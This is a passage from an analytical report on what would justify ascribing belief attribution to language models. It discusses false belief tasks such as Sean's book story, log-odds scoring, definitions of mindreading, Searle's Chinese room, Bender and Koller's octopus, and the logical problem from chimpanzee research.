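# When Language Models Match Humans on Tests of Belief Attribution: What Would Justify Ascribing the Ability to Them

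## Belief attribution and how it is tested

Belief attribution is the ability to represent what another agent believes and to use that to predict or explain what the agent does. People do it constantly, usually without noticing. Suppose a woman parks her car on a street, and a neighbour sees it towed while she is away. The neighbour can predict that she will go back to that street for her car, because she believes it is still there. To make this prediction, the neighbour must distinguish where the car is from where the woman believes it is.

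Psychologists usually treat this ability as part of theory of mind, which also includes reasoning about intentions, emotions and other mental states. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the phrase, using the word "theory" because mental states cannot be observed directly and because inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. Theory of mind is also called mindreading, which Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, prefers as the more neutral term.

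For decades researchers studied belief attribution in children, adults and apes, and they now study it in language models too. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words, based on which words tend to follow which in a very large body of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has about 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from more than 200 billion words. Nobody built a notion of a person or a belief into it. Yet when Trott, Jones and colleagues gave it stories about characters who were mistaken about something, in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), its completions shifted with what the character would know, though less reliably than those of human participants. Newer models make it more pressing to ask what would justify crediting a model with the same ability as people if its answers match theirs.

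### Three separate questions

That question is easily confused with whether the model has beliefs of its own, which Smolin and Wilder (2026) studied in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They took 500 cases in each of three domains and presented every case to a model in 16 ways, sometimes asking for a probability and sometimes for a decision or a bet. The model might have to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, or whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf. Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single number per case from some of the answers, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and tested whether it predicted the remaining answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked these held-out answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

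That is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for predicting such models, but it is very little evidence about whether they can attribute beliefs to others. A model could hold a steady view on whether a patient has kidney disease without representing what the patient's doctor thinks about it. Even in the Werewolf games, Smolin and Wilder measured a belief about who the werewolf is, not about what another player believes.

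A further question is whether a model attributes beliefs to others, which depends on what goes on in the model when it processes a story with people in it. Whether researchers are justified in ascribing that ability to the model depends on the evidence. A model might have the ability even though nobody has a decent test for it, and researchers might be justified in ascribing it and still be wrong. In this report, a person or a model *attributes* a belief to a character, and researchers *ascribe* an ability to a model.

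### The false belief task

Premack and Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Several commentators, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, replied that a convincing test would have to examine whether the subject can attribute a false belief to another. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a test for children in 1983, and it became the standard test.

The version that Trott and colleagues gave to GPT-3 consists of short stories, newly written so that they could not have been in the model's training text. In one, Sean has been reading. He puts his book in a box and takes a sweater out of a basket, and then Anna walks in. From here the story continues in one of two ways.

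- **True belief version.** Sean looks on while Anna takes the book out of the box and puts it in the basket. He goes to the kitchen for some food, then returns, wanting to read on.
- **False belief version.** Sean goes to the kitchen first. Anna moves the book from the box to the basket while he is out. He returns, wanting to read on.

The book ends up in the basket in both versions. Each version ends with an unfinished sentence, either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". The next word should be "basket" in the true belief version, since Sean saw the book go there, and "box" in the false belief version.

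Neither answer alone is much evidence that a reader has tracked Sean's belief. A reader who ignores Sean and reports where the book is will say "basket", which is right in the true belief version. This worry was behind the original demand for a false belief. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) explains that an observer can often predict behavior from the state of the world alone, as when a hungry animal is about to search where the food really is. Similarly, a reader who always names the place where an object started will say "box", which is right in the false belief version, without understanding anything about Sean. Neither shortcut would make a reader switch answers between the two versions.

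| Rule for answering | True belief version (right answer: basket) | False belief version (right answer: box) |
|---|---|---|
| Name the place where the book is | basket (right) | basket (wrong) |
| Name the place where the book started | box (wrong) | box (right) |
| Expect anyone who has left the room to go to the wrong place | box (wrong) | box (right) |
| If Sean watched the move, name the new place; if not, the old one | basket (right) | box (right) |
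| Name the place where Sean believes the book is | basket (right) | box (right) |

Researchers disagree about whether young children use something like the rule about leaving the room. The psychologist William Fabricius holds that children between four and six expect people to act successfully if they have had full perceptual access to a scene and to make mistakes if they have not. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026) disagree in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, basing their case on a comparison of true-belief and false-belief versions of the task. A child who goes by where the object is, or by whether the person had uninterrupted access, should get half of the questions right across the two versions. In the condition they regard as decisive, children who could handle false beliefs also handled true ones. Sean's story can detect the cruder rule about leaving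 the room because he goes to the kitchen in both versions and only the timing differs.

Test designers also use true belief trials for this purpose outside child psychology. *Assessing the integrity of the cognitive processes involved in belief reasoning* describes a nonverbal test, tried on patients with brain damage, in which a woman in a video points at one of two boxes. A patient could do well on the false belief trials by always picking the box she didn't point at, but would then get the true belief trials wrong.

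The wording of a story can also give the answer away, especially to a system that learned from word statistics. Trott and colleagues therefore mentioned each location exactly twice in every passage. (Sean needs a sweater so that the basket comes up a second time.) They also varied which location came first and which came last. Combined with the two versions of Sean's knowledge and the two closing sentences, this gives 16 variants of each story, or 192 passages across the 12 stories.

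As one row of the table shows, a reader who checks only whether Sean watched the move gets both versions right, just like a reader who works out Sean's belief. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* describes this possibility for children, who might pass by reasoning about who had access to which events, without considering beliefs. The contrast between the two versions eliminates the crude rules but not this one, and more stories of the same kind would not eliminate it either.

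### Putting the test to a language model

Given a stretch of text, a language model produces a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. So a researcher can feed in Sean's story up to "goes to get the book from the" and read off how probable the model makes "box" and how probable it makes "basket". Trott and colleagues combined the two into one number, the log-odds:

log-odds = log p(start) − log p(end)

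Here "start" is where the object began (the box) and "end" is where it finished (the basket). The result is positive when the model assigns a higher probability to the box, negative when it assigns a higher probability to the basket, and zero when the two are equally likely. If a location's name is split into several word pieces, the researchers add up the log probabilities of the pieces.

Suppose that in the false belief version a model gives "box" a probability of 0.40 and "basket" 0.10, with the rest spread over other words. The log-odds are log₂(0.40/0.10) = +2, meaning "box" is four times as likely as "basket". In the true belief version it gives "box" 0.15 and "basket" 0.30, so the log-odds are −1, meaning "box" is half as likely. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models (2026)* counts a value above zero as correct for false belief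 and a value of zero or below as correct for true belief, so the model would be scored correct on both versions.

A second model might have a general leaning towards the box, with log-odds of +3 in the false belief version and +1 in the true belief version. It fails the true belief version because it still favours the box there. But the odds of the box are four times lower when Sean has watched the move, so the story affects the model in the right direction. A model can therefore show sensitivity while scoring poorly on accuracy. GPT-3 had a leaning of this kind, favouring the starting place more after "thinks" than after "goes to get". *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on the same passages and reported both accuracy and sensitivity.

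Alternatively, researchers can take the model's most probable next word and mark it right or wrong. "Shelf", for example, would be wrong. This is closer to the human task, in which participants typed one word into a blank. For GPT-3, the two methods gave scores about one percentage point apart. With models further trained to follow instructions, researchers can also ask a direct question and read the reply, as Trott and colleagues did in the 2026 study.

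Researchers do not observe a belief attribution with any of these methods. A probability of 0.40 for "box" is the probability that the text continues with that word, not the model's confidence that Sean believes the book is in the box. Inferring the second from the first requires an argument.

### A minimal and a demanding definition

How much argument it takes to justify ascribing the ability depends on how the ability is defined. Halina uses a minimal definition from Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli, two prominent sceptics about mindreading in animals. On their account, a mindreader produces and uses an internal variable that carries information about another's cognitive state. The variable must vary with that state reliably enough for the mindreader to infer changes in the state from changes in the variable. In symbols, ms = f(cs), where ms is the variable and cs is the other's cognitive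 state.

In Sean's case, this means that something inside the reader takes one value when Sean believes the book is in the box and another when he believes it is in the basket. It should do so whether Sean missed the move because he was in the kitchen, was asleep or had a door blocking his view. The reader must also use it as well as produce it, so a pattern inside a language model that tracked Sean's belief perfectly but had no effect on the next word would not count. The reader need not understand that Sean's state is a *belief*, the sort of thing that can be mistaken.

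Rakoczy (2022) describes metarepresentation as the core of theory of mind. It means representing that other agents represent the world, and how they do so. In its mature form, it includes understanding that another agent's view can differ from one's own, be incompatible with it, and be false. It also includes understanding that this view depends on the aspect under which the agent knows a thing. For example, if Eve sees Adam go into a house but has not heard that he is the new mayor, she will look there for Adam but not for the mayor.

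Sean's story tests whether a reader can handle a false belief, but not whether the reader understands aspects. For that, Rakoczy describes a harder task with an object that is both a pen and a rattle. An agent sees the pen go into one box and later hears a rattle being moved to another, unaware that they are the same object. Children from about age four correctly answer that the agent will look for the pen in the first box.

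An ability can also fall between the two definitions. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, argue that someone could, within limits, track other people's beliefs, including false ones, without representing them as beliefs. If they are right, even consistent success on false belief stories would not be enough to meet the demanding definition.

Researchers' answer to whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind has depended on how they define the term. In a passage quoted in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello concluded from a single body of experiments that chimpanzees definitely have a theory of mind if the term is taken broadly, but perhaps do not if it means an understanding of false beliefs.

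Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, find a related ambiguity. Some researchers mean that a model gives the answers people give, others that it reaches them by the computation people use, and Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from this. Their distinction is separate from the one between minimal and demanding definitions, since a model might conceivably represent beliefs as beliefs through a computation very different from ours. A report that a model "has" or "lacks" the ability is therefore hard to assess unless it specifies what it means by the ability. For example, a model whose internal variable followed Sean's belief through every kind of story, and shaped its answers, would have the ability as Penn and Povinelli define it, but could lack it on Rakoczy's account if it failed on the case of the pen that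 is also a rattle.

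## The argument, and the view that no behaviour could be enough

Whichever definition researchers choose, they need some rule for getting from a model's answers to the ability itself. Trott and colleagues propose one near the end of their paper on GPT-3. Suppose language models behave as though they attribute beliefs, and keep doing so across many experiments with varied materials. It would then make sense, they argue, to credit the models with the ability, provided that we would credit people who gave the same answers. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

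1. The model behaves as we would expect of something that attributes beliefs to others.
2. It does so across a wide range of experiments with diverse stimuli.
3. If human participants behaved this way in the same experiments, we would ascribe the ability to them.
4. Like evidence deserves like treatment, whether it comes from a person or a model.

Therefore, we should ascribe the ability to the model.

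Trott and colleagues leave premise 4 unstated, but the argument needs it. If the same evidence could count for people but not for a model, how we judge people would have no bearing on how we judge the model.

The argument is conditional, so someone can accept it and still think that no model has met its conditions. GPT-3 had not met them, because it had taken only one kind of test and had done worse than people. The conditions are also sufficient, not necessary, so a model that fails some of the experiments might still have the ability. Psychologists often excuse human errors as lapses of memory or attention, and Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, suggest that some of a model's errors might likewise hide a real competence. They add that such excuses need independent evidence, which researchers rarely provide even for humans.

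Trott and colleagues describe several positions on what GPT-3's success means, find persuasive arguments on all sides, and endorse none of them outright. But their conditional is not neutral, because anyone who thinks a language model could never attribute beliefs has to reject it. Three of the five later gave models six different tests in Jones, Trott and Bergen's *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (2024), and agreed with critics that success would not imply theory of mind. They wanted a range of empirical and theoretical evidence, probably including evidence about mechanisms. Some of this is consistent with the earlier argument, because evidence can justify ascribing an ability without guaranteeing that it is there. But if evidence about mechanisms is required, behaviour alone is not sufficient, however varied the experiments.

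### The duck test position

One reason to accept premise 4 is what Trott and colleagues call the duck test position, after the saying that whatever looks, swims and quacks like a duck probably is one. Its supporters think we should ascribe cognitive abilities on the basis of observable behaviour, whatever the subject is made of. Psychologists have used success on false belief tasks to argue that infants and apes represent others' beliefs, so supporters can argue that, for consistency, the same success should be equally persuasive in a model. They can also regard GPT-3 as having a less developed form of the human ability. If a model can acquire this ability from language alone, that undermines the claim that the ability requires an innate mechanism or a social life.

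Someone can accept the argument from varied experiments without going this far. A researcher might think the process behind the answers is what matters, and still treat success across many different experiments as good evidence about that process. Halina reasons about animals in roughly this way.

Trott and colleagues liken the duck test position to the views of two philosophers, Daniel Dennett and Eric Schwitzgebel. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The first uses its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The second uses its design, as people do when they rely on an alarm clock without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. The third, the *intentional stance*, is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs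 to get what it wants. The neighbour who predicted where the woman would go for her towed car was taking this stance.

Dennett holds that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in abundance by taking the intentional stance. He denies that this makes everything a believer. A lectern behaves as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there, but he excludes it because the stance gives us no power to predict its behaviour that we lacked before.

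Dennett also answers the objection that belief would depend on the observer's ignorance, since a being who knew enough physics would have no use for the stance. He imagines Martians who can predict human bodies particle by particle. They foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. Dennett holds that this pattern is objectively there, whether or not anyone looks for it.

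To apply this to belief attribution, a researcher has to take the intentional stance towards a model that may itself be taking that stance towards Sean. The researcher asks whether the best way to predict the model's answers is to suppose that it treats Sean as someone with beliefs. The case of the lectern suggests that this supposition should predict answers to new stories better than a simpler one, such as that the model names the old location whenever the story puts Sean out of the room during the move.

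Dennett also cares more about what is inside a system than the saying about ducks suggests. A thermostat acts as if it believed the room was too cold, but the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its state is hardly about temperature. Suppose engineers give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear, and enough knowledge of geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. Each addition makes the mechanism more complicated and reduces the number of other jobs it could do. Eventually it becomes natural to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. So versatile behaviour limits what kind of mechanism could produce it, and a system's links to the world help determine what its states are about.

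Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as a believer would. People who believe that plaid dungarees are hideous will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, and think less of the taste of a friend who wears them. Anything with the whole pattern of dispositions has the belief, whatever its brain is like and even if it has no brain. But he counts conscious experiences as part of the pattern, such as revulsion at the sight of the dungarees, so a system with no experiences would be a borderline believer at best. He suggests writing "belief" with an asterisk to mean the same pattern without the experiences.

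Schwitzgebel's example is a robot nurse. Someone moves the pills while the robot is away, and when the pills are due it goes to the drawer where it left them, tells people that they are there, and asks whether somebody has moved them. Schwitzgebel expects people to say that the robot believes the pills are in the drawer, and eventually to forget the asterisk. Here the robot, like Sean, has a false belief, and the onlookers attribute it. To show that it can attribute beliefs itself, the robot would have to do something like watch someone move a colleague's pills and then go to warn her that they are not where she thinks.

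### Two ways to read "it makes sense to ascribe"

When Trott and colleagues write that it would make sense to ascribe the ability, they could mean that describing a model as attributing beliefs is a good way to predict its behaviour, or that the model really represents what Sean believes.

Smolin and Wilder distinguish these in their study of whether models have beliefs. They predicted held-out answers, and they also tried a harder test. They fitted their statistical model on two domains (kidney disease and Werewolf, say) and used it to predict a language model's decisions in the third. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models but got considerably worse for weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

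If the conclusion is only about useful prediction, it is modest and premise 4 is hardly controversial, because a description that predicts well is useful whatever it describes. If the conclusion is about what the model represents, it is a hypothesis that competes with other explanations of the same answers, so premise 4 needs a defence. Trott and colleagues seem to intend this stronger claim, since they write of a capacity to "attribute and represent belief states". Penn and Povinelli's minimal definition also needs the stronger claim, because it requires an internal variable that follows the other agent's state.

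Dennett would refuse to choose between the two readings. In his view, to have beliefs is just to behave in ways that can be predicted extensively by attributing beliefs, and that no simpler method would predict as well. But this is a substantive theory of belief, and many who reject the argument from varied experiments also reject the theory.

### Axiomatic rejection

Trott and colleagues use the name *axiomatic rejection* for the view that language models cannot have certain abilities because of what they are, however well they score on tests. *AI and World Models* (2026) takes this view bluntly, claiming that language models have no beliefs, feelings, consciousness or intelligence, and that people think otherwise because they instinctively take the intentional stance towards anything that can converse with them. It therefore attributes the mistake to the same stance that Dennett offers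 as the way to find believers.

People who hold this view and learn that a model has passed a false belief task have to conclude that the task is flawed. Perhaps the model exploited a regularity in the wording that nobody noticed. Trott and colleagues compare this reasoning to a *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes an assumption by deriving an absurdity from it. Researchers have exposed flaws in brain imaging and survey measures in the same way.

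The usual grounds for axiomatic rejection are that language models have no body, no connection between their words and the world, no intentions to communicate, and no social life. Any of these could be a reason to expect a model to fail the test, or a reason to discount its success. The difference matters because a test result can refute only the expectation of failure. Trott and colleagues cite two works for the view, one by the philosopher John Searle and one by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, and the two differ on this point.

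*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate it, the program would answer no, although the story never says so. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching some symbols to others by their shapes. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are stories and questions, and the ones he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. Since he has everything the program could give a computer, he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

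Critics replied that Searle is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and scratch paper, does understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

Searle assumes that the answers are perfect and argues that they still would not show understanding, so his argument gives no reason to expect models to fail the tests. If someone passed Sean's story into the room in Chinese, the Chinese word for "box" would come out, but the man inside would not know that the story had a character called Sean. This is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to say that a model understands beliefs as beliefs.

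It is less clear that the Chinese room counts against the minimal definition. Suppose the man in the room follows rules that require him to keep a slip of paper, change the mark on it whenever Sean's belief would change, and consult it before answering. The room then contains a variable of the sort Penn and Povinelli describe, and nobody in it needs to understand what the mark stands for. Searle would presumably say that the room attributes beliefs only metaphorically, as when people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open.

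Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue instead that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to convey. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. Text supplies only the expressions, so in their view a learner with nothing else cannot work out the pairs, however much text it gets.

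They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages by undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and then cuts in and impersonates one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, and when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being found out. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has never learned what any of these words refer to.

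Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, so success on such a test would count against their view. They consider a case of this kind, in which programs that had learned from separate texts in two languages translated as well as programs that had learned from matched translations. They concede that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggest it would mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. They would then be discounting a success they had predicted would not happen, and anyone who does this whenever a model passes a test has arrived at axiomatic rejection.

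The lack of connection between a language model's words and the world does not seem to be much reason to expect it to fail at belief attribution in Sean's story. A reader who had never heard of baskets, or who found nonsense words in place of "box" and "basket", could still work out which one Sean would name. Lacking a body could cause errors where the answer depends on what people can perceive, such as whether someone could see through a beaded curtain, but it is a weaker reason to discount correct answers. As Schwitzgebel points out, we still find it natural to ascribe a belief to someone who has the right experiences but cannot act on them because of paralysis.

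A person can work out what Sean believes without any communicative intent. Intent matters more when the task is to interpret what someone says. For Bender and Koller, a listener works out a speaker's meaning partly by guessing at the speaker's state of mind, so a system that could not recover intents should do badly on stories that require understanding what a character meant by a remark.

The argument from social life is mostly about learning. Bender and Koller cite experiments in which toddlers learned words from someone who was attending to the same thing as they were, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. This is a reason to doubt that a system could learn to attribute beliefs from text alone. Trott and colleagues designed their experiment to address that doubt, and GPT-3's partial success is evidence against the strongest form of the doubt. Once a model succeeds, its lack of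 a social history is a reason to discount the success only if having an ability depends on how one acquired it. Schwitzgebel denies that having a belief depends on how one acquired it.

### Does attributing beliefs require having them?

A rejecter could also argue that a language model has no beliefs and so cannot attribute any, since to attribute a belief to Sean is to believe something about him, namely that he believes the book is in the box. If this is right, no success on the tests would be evidence of the ability, because the argument does not depend on how the model answers.

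It is hard to show that models have no beliefs without first settling what a belief is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews theories of belief, from those that require little internal structure in a believer to those that require much. It concludes that almost all of them suggest that language agents, which are systems that use a language model to pursue goals, can have beliefs. On Robert Stalnaker's account, for example, people believe something if they are inclined to do what would usually get them what they want, supposing that this belief and the rest of their beliefs were correct. This definition does not refer to neurons or experiences. Theories that require consciousness, as Schwitzgebel's does for full belief, are harder for a model to satisfy.

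In March 2025 Schwitzgebel thought that language models' answers were generally too inconsistent to justify ascribing even belief with an asterisk to them, although he made an allowance for common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first said iron, but by the end of the same answer it had concluded that the element was cobalt.

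Newer models appear more consistent. Smolin and Wilder gave models equivalent decisions framed in three ways: as a probability above which to act, as penalties for two kinds of error, and as a bet. Weaker models changed their decisions with the framing, while the strongest largely did not. The decisions concerned only yes-or-no questions in three domains, so models may still be incoherent elsewhere, but the result weakens the case for a blanket denial.

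The claim that attributing a belief is itself a belief is also open to doubt. On Penn and Povinelli's minimal definition, a mindreader does not have to believe anything. The demanding definition requires more, and a rejecter could insist that only a believer can represent another's view of the world. The rejecter would then have to explain why nothing inside a model counts as a belief. The likely explanations are that the model's words have no connection to the world, that it has no experiences, or that it only runs a program. The argument from having no beliefs therefore adds little to these explanations.

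### If no behaviour could settle the matter

A drawback of axiomatic rejection, according to Trott and colleagues, is that no behavioural evidence could ever resolve whether a given class of agents can reason about the mental states of others. If a model matched people on a thousand varied experiments, someone who held this view would conclude only that the experiments were flawed. That conclusion is harder to defend because psychologists use many of the same experiments on children. Either the tests are poor measures for children too, or they are valid for humans but not for models, a view that Trott and colleagues call differential construct validity.

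A rejecter can reply, with Searle, that the adequacy of behavioural tests is itself in dispute, so the rejecter's view can't be faulted merely for implying that behaviour could not settle the matter. For Searle, what matters is whether a machine has causal powers equal to those of the brain. This fairly answers the charge of dodging evidence, but it would help someone assess a particular model only if they knew which causal powers mattered and how to look for them.

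The rejecter's best answer seems to start from how we judge people. Millière and Buckner observe that a test's validity depends on background assumptions about those who take it. Psychologists have independent reasons to think that humans have a theory of mind for the tests to measure: it emerges early, is specific to agents, and can vary independently of general intelligence. We interpret a child's success on a false belief task against this background. A model could give the same answers without any such background, so the two sets of answers would not be alike as evidence, and premise 4 would not apply.

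This is a good objection, and defenders of the argument from varied experiments have to answer it. But it is no longer axiomatic, because anyone who says that the background evidence is missing admits that it could turn up. Millière and Buckner want researchers to look for it by studying how models process information. Someone who raises the objection might also ask whether a model's success is specific to stories about agents, as the human ability appears to be. Schwitzgebel thinks that even sceptics should be this open to evidence, because ruling out belief in AI purely because its architecture is different cuts the inquiry short.

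### Which grounds still describe the models of 2026

Several of the usual grounds concern how developers build models, which has changed. Bender and Koller explicitly limit their argument to systems trained only to predict text. They allow that a system could learn some meaning from text together with photographs, or from conversations that carry signals of whether an utterance succeeded. By 2026 many of the most powerful models could take in and produce images, audio or even video (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026).

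Developers also train models by reinforcement. In one common method, people rate a model's outputs, and further training makes outputs like the ones they prefer more likely. Trott and colleagues excluded models trained on such ratings from their analysis because the training signal is arguably no longer just the statistics of language. So it is no longer accurate to say that nothing connects a model's words to the world, although one can still argue that the connections are thin. If Dennett is right about the thermostat, each new connection narrows down what a system's internal states could be about.

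The charge that models have no communicative intent is harder to assess. People's ratings carry some information about what speakers want, and models now act as agents that run programs, send messages and respond to the results, so it is hard to maintain that they have no agency of any kind. Whether a model ever means something by what it writes is still disputed, and observing that it pursues a task does not settle the question.

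Models also take part in more social interaction than GPT-3 did. The Werewolf transcripts that Smolin and Wilder used came from games between frontier models, in which players try to persuade one another to vote with them. This is social interaction of a sort, but very different from a childhood among people who notice what a child is looking at and name it. Models still have no bodies, apart from those that control robots.

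Keller and Eisenmann respond to another dismissal, that a system trained to predict the next word cannot be doing anything sophisticated inside. They compare this objective with those of evolution, such as staying alive and reproducing, which are just as simple but led animals to defend territory and form social bonds. They also object to treating cognition as all or nothing, whereas Searle insisted that a computer's understanding was zero, not partial. They conclude only that it is premature to dismiss the possibility that models understand, which is far from showing that they do.

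None of these developments affects Searle's own reason for rejection. A model that takes in pictures, learns from people's ratings and acts on the world is still running a program, and he denied that running a program could ever be enough.

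## Why varied experiments count for more than repeated ones

Even if behaviour can be evidence of belief attribution, we still have to say which behaviour counts, and for how much. Premise 2 of the argument from varied experiments requires success across a wide range of experiments with diverse stimuli. Trott and colleagues took this requirement from Halina, who was defending research on chimpanzees against the objection that a subject could pass the test by responding to what it observes, without representing anyone's mental state. The objection applies equally to Sean and his book. Halina concedes that no single experiment can rule out this possibility, but argues that a varied collection can still provide good evidence against it.

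### The logical problem

*Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) describes an experiment that helped convince many psychologists that chimpanzees understand something about seeing. Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello put a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one on opposite sides of an enclosure with two barriers. A trainer hid food on the subordinate's side of one barrier, with the dominant's door either open or closed, and then let both animals in, the subordinate slightly ahead. Subordinates were more likely to get the food if the door had been closed. They were also more likely to get it if the trainer had moved the food while the door was closed, or if they faced a different dominant from the one that had watched.

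The subordinate may have known what its competitor had seen, or it may only have known that a dominant who is in view while food is hidden usually ends up with the food. The second explanation is an example of the *behaviour-reading hypothesis*, according to which a subject links observable situations directly to behaviour without representing any mental state.

Such a hypothesis is easy to construct. Roche, in *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection*, imagines a child who correctly predicts that her dog will run after a bone. She may notice that the dog's eyes are open and that nothing blocks its line of gaze, judge that it sees the bone, and expect it to chase bones it sees. Or she may notice the same things and, without judging that it sees the bone, expect her dog to run after a bone whenever its eyes are open and nothing is in the way. She makes the same prediction from the same evidence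 in both cases.

The psychologists Daniel Povinelli, Jennifer Vonk and Derek Penn developed this into a general argument, now known as the *logical problem*. Let *s* be an observable situation, *cs* another agent's cognitive state, and *b* the agent's behaviour. Then the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can observe a mental state directly, so a mindreader has to infer it from the situation (s → cs).
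2. To predict anything, the mindreader must also know how agents in that state behave (cs → b).
3. Anyone who knows both of these also knows that the situation leads to the behaviour (s → b).
4. Knowing s → b is enough to make the prediction, so a correct prediction is no evidence that the subject represented cs.

The sceptics accept the experimental results. Penn and Povinelli even say that nobody has ever disputed that chimpanzees act as if they understand that others can see. They object that experiments of this kind could not distinguish the two explanations, whatever the animals did. Povinelli and Vonk (2004) argue in *We don't need a microscope to explore the chimpanzee's mind* that the difficulty arises because a system for reasoning about mental states depends on a system for representing behaviour, which makes it hard to tell whether an animal has both or only the second.

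In *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?* (2020), Povinelli recalls his own studies in which seven chimpanzees could beg for food from either of two people. They immediately chose someone facing them over someone with their back turned. But when one person wore a blindfold over the eyes and the other wore one over the mouth, the chimpanzees at first begged from both about equally. Povinelli concluded that they were not reasoning about seeing. After a lecture, a philosopher asked him whether, by his own reasoning, success on the test would have shown anything. Povinelli had no answer, and later came to think it would not have.

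The same reasoning applies to the false belief task, because a reader can get both versions of Sean's story right by checking only whether he watched the move.

### A difficulty for every theory

Halina's first reply is that the problem the sceptics raise would affect any experiment, though they present it as a flaw that better ones could fix. Mindreaders are not telepathic, so even a perfect one would have to rely on observable situations, and would therefore know everything a behaviour-reader needs. Any subject that passes a test of mindreading has shown that it could have passed without mindreading.

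Halina identifies the argument as a version of the *theoretician's dilemma*, which the philosopher Carl Hempel discussed in 1958. If a theory's unobservable entities serve their purpose, they connect some observations with others. But then a law could connect those observations directly, and scientists could drop the entities. For example, a doctor could stop talking about infections and record only which exposures precede which symptoms. Hempel replied that being able to eliminate theoretical terms is no reason to do so, since they may help scientists reach their goals. Halina gives the same reply about the terms that a mindreader would use. We can redescribe a chimpanzee's success without crediting it with an idea of seeing, but we also need to ask which description explains and predicts more.

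In *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, Buckner reaches a similar diagnosis by asking how anything can represent more than the cues it detects. We recognise cows by their look, their mooing and the smell of manure, and our idea of a cow correlates more closely with those cues than with cows. Someone could fool us with a horse in a cow costume, a hidden loudspeaker and some manure. Yet we do not conclude that people think only about cow-like looks and smells. Buckner thinks that a sceptic about chimpanzee mind-reading must explain why chimpanzees are different.

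Attempts to design one decisive experiment seem to support Halina. Buckner examines one proposed by the philosopher Robert Lurz. A subordinate chimpanzee first learns that a dominant takes yellow bananas but ignores fake orange ones. It then learns, using objects other than bananas, that a red transparent screen makes yellow things look orange. Finally, a yellow banana is placed where the dominant sees it through a red screen. Lurz argued that if the subordinate goes for the banana, it must understand that the banana looks orange to the dominant. But Buckner points out that the subordinate could instead have grouped "yellow thing behind a red screen" with "orange thing in plain view" as situations that lead to the same behaviour. It would then expect the dominant to ignore the banana, and would not need to consider how the banana looks to anyone.

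Halina calls the sceptics' position a second-order behaviourism. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner wanted psychologists to explain animals' behaviour without appealing to unobservable states, and she thinks the sceptics assume that animals predict one another's behaviour without appealing to them either. Povinelli objects to the label. He credits chimpanzees with rich and abstract mental representations of what they perceive, and says only that they *need* not represent mental states to do what they do. His objection to the label seems fair, but it does not weaken the comparison with Hempel, whose dilemma was also about what one needs.

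It may be unreasonable to demand that an experiment refute every behaviour-reading hypothesis, but that is not a reason to believe that chimpanzees or language models are mindreaders.

### Mill's methods

Halina's second reply gives the positive reason for varying experiments. It relies on two methods that John Stuart Mill set out in the nineteenth century for finding out whether one thing goes with another. In the *method of difference*, an experimenter changes one factor, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the effect comes and goes with that factor. In the *method of agreement*, the experimenter keeps that factor and changes everything else. If the effect persists and the factor is the only thing the situations have in common, the factor is probably what matters.

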